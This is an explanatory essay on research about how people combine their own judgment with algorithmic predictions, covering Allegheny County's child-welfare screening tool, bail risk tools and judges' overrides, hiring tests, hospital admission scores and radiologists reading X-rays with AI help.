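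This measure is a poor guide to which of them made better decisions. The hotline's decision partly determines the outcome, since a child is more likely to go into foster care if the county investigates. The tool also has an advantage on this measure because its designers built it to predict that outcome, while staff were often trying to judge something else. When Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine workers and four supervisors in 2021, the staff talked about immediate safety, such as whether there was food in the house or whether a parent was on drugs, and did not try to predict foster care two years ahead. Many regarded a repeat report as weak evidence of danger, because separated parents sometimes report each other out of spite.

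Some of the decisions the researchers watched show what the tool missed. One report, about a teenager whose family had a long history in the county's records, scored 20. The worker wanted to screen it out because the teenager was already in custody and an investigation would serve no purpose. Another report scored only 11, but the worker recommended screening it in because it combined alleged drug use, young children, untreated dental problems and an earlier truancy case. The worker would have screened it out if only one or two of these had been present. The teenager's case resembles a broken-leg case because one fact settles it. The other required the worker to weigh several ordinary facts together, a task at which people have usually done worse than formulas.

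Workers also thought the tool scored poor families too high, because the county has records of families that use public services but not of those that pay for a private therapist. Correcting for this would have narrowed the racial gap even if workers gave no thought to race. Several said they ignored race, while five said they considered how racial bias might have affected who got reported. The interviews are only a rough guide to why staff had disagreed with the tool, because they took place three years after the decisions in the table and the tool had changed by then.

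Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared staff decisions made with the tool to those made before it, using nearly 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the hotline screened in reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving only white children. After the tool was introduced, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with similar scores and other characteristics, it fell from 6.4 points to 3.3. The gap in how often reports led to a child's removal from home within three months also fell by about half, though that estimate is less certain.

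These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a tool can have a larger racial gap than staff do and still make staff more consistent. Before the hotline had the tool, it was more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same high score. Applying the same rule to all of the highest scores gives staff less room to treat such families differently. The gap shrank most among these reports, by 6 points, and Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of that decrease to the flag.

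The glitch makes this explanation less convincing, because it suppressed more than two thirds of the flags due in the tool's first 17 months. High scores without a flag may have had a similar effect, or something else may have changed at the hotline in 2016. Two of the three researchers also helped build the tool. Their study offers some evidence that the gap narrowed without harming children. The share of reports that the hotline screened out, only for a child to enter foster care within six months, fell from 1.5% to 1.2% among reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% among those involving Black children.

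### Trials of similar tools

The county introduced its tool for every worker at once, so no study of it can fully separate the tool's effect from other changes. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem in a 2022 randomised trial elsewhere. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, child protection workers in the trial saw a risk score for only some reports, chosen at random. Access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. It also reduced racial disparities in contact with the child protection system, especially among low-risk children, although only 4% of the children in that system were Black.

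Injuries are a better test of these decisions than foster care, because the authorities themselves decide whether to remove a child. The results suggested that having the score let workers concentrate on other important details of the allegation. If so, the score helped partly by summarising the family's history, and workers could benefit from it even when they did not follow it. But the trial compared decisions made with and without a score, so it does not show whether the overrides themselves prevented injuries.

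*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives a less encouraging picture of how people use such scores. The study analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care within two years. The transcripts record what people said as they decided, so unlike interviews, they do not depend on memory.

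Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, saying that the tool relied too much on the family's past or had too little information about the family's present circumstances. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score, and no sign that workers objected to the tool on principle.

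The workers' criticisms of the tool were reasonable, and Allegheny's staff made similar ones. But a team that discounts every score it disagrees with gains little from the tool, because a score can improve a decision only if it sometimes changes someone's mind. During the Allegheny glitch, a score that looked too low for the family's file often was too low, so discounting it was usually right. With correct inputs, the same surprising score may be a better assessment of the family's history than the worker's own. Discounting surprising scores therefore protects a hotline from faulty data, but it can also keep workers from learning from good data unless they can tell which they have.

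### The tool today

Allegheny County has revised the tool several times. The second version, from November 2018, stopped predicting repeat reports, which the designers too had come to see as a problematic measure of risk. It dropped public benefits records as an input and added birth records. It also began recommending that staff screen out low-scoring reports that involve no young children. Staff can reject this recommendation without a supervisor's approval.

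A third version followed in July 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was the most recent version and that supervisors still made the final decision. For reports at either extreme, the tool now shows a "high risk" or "low risk" message without a number, so a worker cannot tell from the screen whether a flagged family only just reached the threshold. To judge whether the flag makes sense, the worker has to go back to the call and the records.

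## Testing whether judges, hiring managers and doctors know something the model does not

Researchers could study how staff at the Allegheny County hotline handled wrong scores because the county later worked out what the scores should have been. Researchers usually have only a model's predictions, people's decisions and some of the outcomes, and must infer from these whether the people knew something the model did not. This is especially hard with judges, because a judge's decision often prevents anyone from seeing whether it was right.

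### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the United States, a judge usually decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until trial. A defendant who goes home may miss a court date or commit a new crime, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have done the same. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in a 2017 paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. A dataset has selective labels when it contains outcomes only for the cases that people decided one way.

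Lenders have this problem too. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved someone the model would have rejected, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid. It had no repayment record for applicants the officer had rejected but the model would have approved, because they never got a loan.

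We can't safely fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that people with the same score behave alike, because the judge may know something that the score leaves out. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, but the judge knows that 60 of them have a relative who will bring them to court. If the judge released all 100, 6 of those 60 (10%) would miss their court date, and so would 20 of the other 40 (50%). The judge releases the 60 and detains the 40.

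The court's records show 60 releases and 6 missed dates, a rate of 10%. A researcher who applies that rate to the 40 people in jail will conclude that releasing everyone would lead to only 10 missed dates, and that the judge jailed 36 people unnecessarily. Releasing everyone would actually lead to 26 missed dates, because 20 of the 40 people in jail would miss theirs. The researcher would therefore mistake the judge's good use of private information for an error. But the records would look the same if all 100 defendants had a 10% risk and the judge had jailed 40 of them arbitrarily.

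Without making assumptions about the 40, a researcher can say only that releasing everyone would lead to between 6 and 46 missed dates, which is usually too wide a range to be useful.

### Comparing judges who see similar cases

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so we can compare judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a second judge gets another 100 defendants like these and releases 80 of them, the 60 with a helpful relative and 20 of the others. Of those released, 16 miss their court date, or 20%. A third judge releases all 100, and 26 miss it. The rate rises from 10% to 20% to 26% as the judges become more lenient, so the stricter judges must have been detaining riskier people. If they had been choosing at random, all three rates would be about the same.

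Few courts have a judge who releases everyone, so researchers often have to extrapolate from the most lenient judges. A straight line through the first two judges would predict 30% for the third, not 26%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the shape of the line they fit.

In a well-known 2018 study of bail, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges. A lenient judge releases many defendants, whose outcomes are then known. Researchers can have a model choose which of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and then compare the results. The law required these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or commit a new crime, according to the review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). This makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing some other legitimate goal.

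In simulations, the model could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. Stricter judges detained extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges released. Judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people who faced a serious one. A model that imitated the judges also did better than they did, just as Goldberg's equations had outperformed the clinicians they imitated.

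Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting a model decide the cases where they made these mistakes would improve decisions. Whether letting it decide every case would help depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

### Overrides of a bail tool

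Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a model the judges had not seen. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied actual overrides. Its data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new crime, then recommended release or detention. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

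A judge may override the tool because they disagree about how many people should be released, which is not a mistake about risk. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (missing court or being arrested for a new crime) there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. They filled in the missing outcomes by extrapolating from more lenient judges, as in the example above.

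On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct among released defendants than the tool's would have, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. About 69% did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random, although that figure has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way.

Simpler figures support the surprising result of the comparison with random choice. Misconduct did not rise with leniency. The rate was 15.9% among the people judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7%, give or take 2 points, if everyone had been released. The judges were detaining about one defendant in six without noticeably lowering the risk among the rest. The tool's advantage was also modest. Releasing only the people it recommended for release, about 84% of defendants, would have led to a misconduct rate of 13.8%.

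These results rely heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could only place the share of judges who did worse than the tool between 0% and 98%, by assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant. With random assignment, the main finding held under several methods of extrapolation and definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted offences by their cost to society.

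The judges also had little chance to learn about defendants. They generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included some facts the tool ignored, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges who question defendants at length might do better.

### What the better judges used

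The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool, and this was not just luck. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the 10% reliably. To study what set good judges apart, Angelova and colleagues used a looser definition, counting a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the tool. By this definition, misconduct was 1.5 points lower under high-skill judges than under the tool, and 3.5 points higher under low-skill judges.

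High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. Angelova and colleagues fitted a model to each group's decisions, using only facts the tool also used, and the two models performed almost identically. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they used information the tool did not use.

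Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people whose written reports showed that they had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release people whose reports contained a pretrial officer's warning or a charge of violence against an adult, both of which did predict misconduct. Low-skill judges also overreacted after handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

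In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, and less on race. The sample is small, and people do not always know what influences them.

The better judges were more likely to order supervision, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, as a condition of release, which may explain some of their success. If these measures prevented misconduct, the judges improved outcomes without being better at predicting who was dangerous. That would still be a good reason to let them decide, but it would not be evidence that they had private information about risk.

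Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were high-skill. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have to measure their results.

### A trial in which the judge did better than the tool

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about human judgment. They ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that recommends either cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money, or release on a signed promise to return. The judge saw the tool's output in a random half of about 1,900 cases.

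The trial gets around selective labels when it compares decisions made with and without the tool. Because defendants are assigned to the two groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released, and the researchers don't need to know that number. If 15 released defendants miss court in one group and 12 in the other, the judge in the second group must have required cash bail from about 3 more of the people who would have missed court.

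Seeing the tool's output did not significantly change how often the judge was right. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see the output and in about 25% when the judge did. The tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

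The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its performance. The uncertainty comes from the less than 10% of cases in which the judge imposed cash bail and the tool would have released the defendant. In most disagreements, the judge released someone for whom the tool would have imposed cash bail, so the outcome was visible.

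This result can be consistent with the bail study because the two made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Wisconsin tool's recommendations as they stood, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still make more mistakes if it recommends bail too often. The Wisconsin judge may have been right to override the tool mainly because it was too harsh in general. In that case, changing the cutoff would provide much of the benefit of the overrides, just as recalibration does for a sales forecast that is always too low.

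### Hiring managers, and people who want something else

Employers face selective labels too, because they never see how the applicants they turned down would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied managers who could hire against a job test's recommendation. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires overall. If managers had mostly been acting on useful private information, those who overrode the test more often should have made better hires.

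This evidence is about managers' general habits, so some individual overrides could still have been good. Managers who override often might also have less choice, for instance because their branch attracts weaker applicants, so it matters whether the managers being compared had similar applicants.

A manager could also reply that the company is measuring the wrong thing. Suppose it judges hires by how long they stay. One applicant would stay 18 months and earn the company €1,500 a month after wages, or €27,000 in total. Another would stay 12 months and earn it €3,000 a month, or €36,000 in total. The test favours the first, but the manager is right to prefer the second. The company can check this defence by also measuring output. The defence fails if the manager's hires leave sooner and produce no more while they are there.

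Judges sometimes have goals other than preventing reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in the sentencing of serious crimes in Virginia. The scores influenced sentences, but the study found no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. Part of the reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may still accept the model's estimate of the risk.

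### Swapping doctors' decisions

Studies of doctors who depart from guidelines have mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not fit. Doctors may also respond to things about a patient that nobody measured.

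Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such unmeasured information. The test is whether the doctor can tell apart patients whose inputs to the model are the same, rather than whether the doctor is more accurate than the model.

The researcher pairs patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as close to identical as possible. For each pair, the researcher flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the doctor's two decisions. The researcher then counts how many decisions are wrong, and repeats the coin flips and the count many times. If the doctor had no information beyond the recorded facts, the swapped decisions should be about as good as the real ones. If the real decisions are better than nearly all the swapped versions, the doctor probably knew something that wasn't recorded.

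Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for these patients, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse and which a doctor can ask about. The researchers counted a case as serious if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

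They found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctor's two decisions would not change how many were correct, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctor admitted one patient and discharged the other, and exactly one of them was a serious case. The doctor had admitted the serious case in 42 of those 44 pairs. Coin flips would do this well less than once in ten billion attempts.

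Yet the doctors were no more accurate than the score. The table compares their decisions with rules that admit everyone whose score is above a cutoff.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other cases discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

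The rule with the most correct decisions would send home more than a quarter of the serious cases, which no hospital would accept. Admitting patients with a score above 1 is a more realistic alternative. For every 1,000 patients, this rule would admit about 60 fewer than the doctors did and miss roughly 4 additional serious cases. So doctors can have information the score lacks and still make decisions that are arguably no better than those based on the score alone.

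The test gives strong evidence that no model restricted to those nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew. Some of that extra knowledge may have been in the patient's file, in which case a model with more inputs could use it. Letting doctors override the score might still not improve decisions, because people may combine what they know with a model's output badly, as radiologists have done in experiments.

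Admission itself may have affected some of the outcomes. An admitted patient is more likely to get an urgent procedure than one sent home, which would make the decision to admit look right. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is small here, because a different specialist decides on the procedure and because the definition of a serious case includes patients who went home and came back. Admission would have to account for a great many of the 42 pairs to explain the whole 42-to-2 split.

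A negative result would be harder to interpret. If doctors admitted everyone, both patients in every pair would have the same decision, so the test could find nothing even if the doctors knew a great deal. The test also works poorly when a model uses hundreds of inputs, because few patients have a close match.

### Cases that look the same to every model

No two chest X-rays are identical, so they can't be matched pixel by pixel. Alur, Raghavan and Shah's *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) replaces identical cases with a looser idea, algorithmic indistinguishability. Given a set of models that someone might realistically use, a group of cases is indistinguishable if, within the group, no model's predictions have more than a negligible relationship with the outcomes.

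For the bakery, such a group might be all the Saturdays for which every available model forecasts sales of about 120 loaves. Sales still vary among those Saturdays, but the models can't predict which will be busier. If the manager's guesses tend to be higher for the Saturdays with higher sales, she is adding information that none of the models provides.

The formal definition uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Write f for a model's prediction and Y for the outcome. A group is indistinguishable if, for every model in the set,

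|Cov(f, Y)| ≤ α

within the group, where α is a small number. Alur and colleagues divide all the cases into groups like this. Within each group, they fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the person's prediction, h. If predictions and outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 1, the line's mean squared error is lower than that of any model in the set by at least

4 Cov(h, Y)² − 2α.

The first term is what the person's judgment contributes, and the second allows for groups that are only approximately indistinguishable. If the person's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes in some group, the fitted line is flat and those predictions have no effect on the result. The method is much like shrinking a planner's adjustments by a separate multiplier for each group. An organisation can also work out the groups before it learns the outcome, so it knows when to ask for a person's opinion.

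The method detects two kinds of human advantage. A person may have a fact that the models lack, or may be better at reading the data that the models have. In a second experiment in the paper, people looked at photographs of teams that had tried an "escape room" puzzle and guessed whether each team had got out. A model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But people's guesses still helped to predict the result among teams that the model rated about the same. People could see the whole photograph, while the model had only the 33 features.

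### Chest X-rays and the value of information

The main experiment compared three radiologists with eight models from a public competition to read chest X-rays. They all judged 500 X-rays for several conditions, including atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists were about as good as the models at spotting it. All eight models reported a collapse in 148 of the patients (29.6%). Within this group, however, each radiologist scored higher than every model on a measure of correlation with the true diagnosis.

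The choice of measure matters a great deal here because a model that gives everyone in a group the same answer has a correlation of zero, however often it is right. The error rates in the paper imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not, which gives the following counts.

| | Collapses found (of 106) | Patients correctly cleared (of 42) | Correct in total (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
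| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Two radiologists each classified one more patient correctly than the models did, and the third was clearly less accurate. The radiologists had information that the models' classifications lacked, since they could identify some of the patients without a collapse. But in doing so they missed collapses that the models had detected.

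These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from reading the image differently, and a better model might learn to do the same. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the true diagnosis, so some of the advantage may reflect habits that radiologists share, including mistakes. Doctors in a clinic can also examine the patient, which might give them a further advantage that this experiment could not detect.

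The value of the radiologists' information depends on what the hospital does with it. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better the expected result is when someone makes the best choice with it than when they make the best choice without it. Information that would never change the choice has no value for that decision, even if it makes the prediction more accurate.

Among the 148 patients, the chance of a collapse was 72%. It was 79% when radiologist 1 also reported a collapse and 49% when radiologist 1 saw none. Predicting 79% or 49% for each patient, instead of 72% for all of them, would reduce the mean squared error by about 8%. But if the hospital gave a follow-up scan to anyone with at least a 20% chance of a collapse, it would scan all 148 patients whatever the radiologist reported.

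If the hospital instead let radiologist 1 overrule the models, it would avoid 18 unnecessary scans and miss 17 collapses. That is worthwhile only if missing a collapse is at most about 6% worse than an unnecessary scan, which is hard to believe. Radiologist 1's opinion would be more useful if the hospital could scan only 113 of the 148 patients that day. Scanning the 113 in whom radiologist 1 also saw a collapse would find 89 collapses, compared with about 81 if the hospital chose 113 patients at random.

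## How people weigh their own knowledge against the model's prediction

The radiologists who competed with eight models could see things that the models had missed, but letting them overrule the models would have barely improved the predictions, at best. People with useful information can improve on a model only if they can tell which cases it matters in and how much to change the prediction. Experiments can show where people make mistakes in these judgments, because the researchers control what participants know and can calculate the best possible answer.

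### Naive advice weighting

An easy way to use a model's prediction is to treat it as a second opinion and settle on something in between. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting if the person blends the two predictions in the same proportion every time, whether or not they know something extra:

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × model's prediction

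Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that stays the same from case to case.

Suppose the bakery manager is worse than the model at forecasting an ordinary Saturday. She would guess 100 loaves, while the model correctly forecasts 120. On the Saturday of the street market, she correctly judges that the market will add 30 loaves, so she guesses 130. The model's inputs don't include the market, so it forecasts 120 again. She always averages her guess with the model's forecast, so w is 0.5.

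| | Her own guess | Model's forecast | Her final forecast | Best possible forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Saturday | 100 | 120 | 110 | 120 |
| Market Saturday | 130 | 120 | 125 | 150 |

She moves too far from the model's prediction on the ordinary Saturday and not far enough on the market Saturday. Choosing a different constant weight for her own judgment would not fix both errors. Trusting herself less would help on ordinary Saturdays but hurt on the day of the market, and trusting herself more would do the opposite.

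Even a weight that changed from day to day would not get her to 150, because every weighted average of 120 and 130 lies between them. Her guess of 130 combines a good estimate of the market's effect with a poor estimate of ordinary sales. The best forecast adds her 30 loaves for the market to the model's estimate of ordinary sales. So instead of averaging, she should leave the forecast alone on ordinary Saturdays and add only her estimate of the market's effect on market Saturdays.

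Averaging is sensible when two people estimate something from the same facts and their errors are independent and equally large, because the average then has half the mean squared error of either estimate. But when only one of them knows a relevant fact, averaging reduces that fact's effect on the final estimate.

### Forecasting demand for 20 products

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested whether people behave like this manager. In their first online experiment, each participant forecast demand for 20 products. For some participants, the private information always had little effect on demand, and for others it always had a large effect. A third group had a mixture of the two.

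Errors were 20% to 61% higher in the group that saw a mix of both kinds of product than in the groups that saw only one kind, which suggests that people had trouble telling when their private information mattered. They stayed too close to the algorithm's prediction when that information was valuable and moved too far from it when the information was not. The comparison is fair because all the groups had to do the same kind of mental arithmetic. People who saw only one kind of product could give their private information the same weight every time, but no single weight suits both kinds.

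In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. Without that information, people can't know which of their facts the algorithm lacks. The planners at the European grocery retailer might not have added extra sales for sunny weather if they had kept in mind that the system already had the weather forecast. The participants did not need to know how the algorithm combined its features, and people who see all of a model's workings sometimes become worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they have too much to take in.

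In a third experiment, researchers tried to stop participants from averaging by encouraging them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. This reduced error by 34%. The bakery manager, for example, would ask how many loaves the market will add without first estimating how many the shop will sell. This approach may have done better than a list of features because it addresses both faults of naive advice weighting, while the list mainly helps people see which cases call for an adjustment. However, the two percentages come from separate experiments, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

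The advice is safest when the private fact is unrelated to anything the model uses. Otherwise, people can follow the advice exactly and still count part of an effect twice. For example, the bakery's winter forecasts already include part of the effect of home football games.

### Cases outside the training data

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, the same three researchers and Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo found a similar problem with unusual cases. A sales model trained on days between 0 and 30°C may forecast those days well but do badly on a day of 38°C, so people should adjust its forecasts more on such unusual days than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected people to adjust by about the same amount on both instead.

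When participants in an online experiment faced a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases, their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who faced only one kind. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 20% to 61% in the demand experiment, which used ordinary prediction error. Unlike distance from the best possible prediction, that measure includes noise, so the same mistake makes a smaller percentage difference.

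The researchers then added two labels, a warning that a case had feature values outside the training data and an endorsement that its values were ordinary. In the second experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements*, warnings reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. That endorsements helped suggests people had been adjusting ordinary predictions too much, as well as adjusting unusual ones too little. The labels did not solve the whole problem. If they had also halved the distance in the first experiment, the mixed group would still have been roughly 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than the other groups.

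Labels that mark cases as outside the training range need a cutoff, and people might overreact to a warning about a case just past it, such as a day of 31°C. The researchers tested this in a third experiment with cases only just outside the range, and the labels still helped.

Warnings are easy to produce because a computer can compare each new case with the training data. It can't warn about a street market that isn't in its data, so people have to recognise for themselves when they have private information. A simple check of each feature's range would also miss odd combinations, such as a December Saturday at 25°C, because the temperature and the date are each ordinary on their own. Even with a warning, the manager still has to work out whether a very hot day will raise or lower bread sales.

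### Radiologists with and without AI

Professionals also have trouble combining their judgment with a model's. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first version 2023, latest August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and an AI's estimated probability of each disease, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three.

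The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. The history, which included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, was therefore private information. The radiologists knew this. Before they started, they also saw the AI's output for 50 example patients and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly.

Most of the radiologists read each X-ray once, under one of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A further 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers see how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

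Few of these diseases have a definitive test, so the researchers measured each reading's accuracy by how closely it matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results also held with several other standards, including one that used only the clearest cases.

On the two broad kinds of abnormality in the main analysis, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. They also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, reducing their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

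On average, the gains and losses from using the AI cancelled out. Radiologists were more accurate with the AI when it was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The AI also helped when they would have been unsure on their own, but made them less accurate when they would have been confident that the disease was absent.

The radiologists could have gained a good deal by combining the AI's predictions with their own well. Given one patient with a disease and one without, the AI assigns a higher probability of disease to the patient who has it 85% of the time. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's would do so 88% of the time. The radiologists' judgments therefore contained information that the AI's predictions did not, but the radiologists lost the benefit when they combined the two themselves.

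### Too little weight, and counting the X-ray twice

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with someone who follows the rules of probability. This is easiest to describe in odds, where a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Such a person multiplies their own odds by the strength of the new evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not. The formula that best described the radiologists was

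final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

Both exponents would be 1 for someone who combined the evidence perfectly. If a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, independent evidence with a strength of 9 should raise that to 90%. With an exponent of 0.26, it rises only to 64%.

When radiologists were less accurate with the AI than without it, the cause was correlation neglect. They treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself have made them less accurate, because an adjustment in the right direction still helps when it is too small.

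Suppose 20% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 60% probability that the patient has it. The AI estimates 40% from the same shadow. She has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI's estimate is lower than hers, so she should probably lower her own. If she forgets that both estimates rely on the same shadow, she compares the AI's 40% with the usual 20% and raises her estimate instead, to about 65% with the exponents above.

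She would have done better with naive advice weighting, because an average of 40% and 60% cannot be above 60%. Keeping the estimate between the two predictions is a useful safeguard when both rest on the same evidence, but it is a mistake when the person has a separate fact to add.

Agarwal and colleagues' theory predicted that ignoring the overlap would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction moved their estimates an average of 4 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In another 25%, where the theory predicted a benefit, it moved them nearly 10 points closer. In the remaining half, where the theory gave no clear prediction, it moved them about 3 points further away. These effects nearly cancel, which fits the lack of any average benefit. The researchers had not specified this part of the analysis in advance,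 but the formula with double-counting fitted the data much better than versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap.

Distrust of AI seems unlikely to be the main reason for the low weight, since only 16% of the radiologists thought the tool was inaccurate, and people also discount what other people tell them. In the experiments in *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people drew coloured balls from an urn to work out what was in it. Participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched. A simpler experiment with 4,489 people from a more educated population gave similar results.

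People may also follow an AI too little because they are overconfident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI. These participants followed the AI too little, even though they gave its assessments about the right weight, because they treated their own impressions as more reliable than they were. Telling such people how accurate the AI is would not help much, because they already judge that correctly. The radiologists' results partly fit this explanation. In a 2026 analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, Martin found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Experience did not reliably predict who would gain.

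### Dividing the cases

An organisation can stop asking people to combine their own judgment with a model's prediction if they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues found that when an AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and better still if they did not see the prediction. They conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

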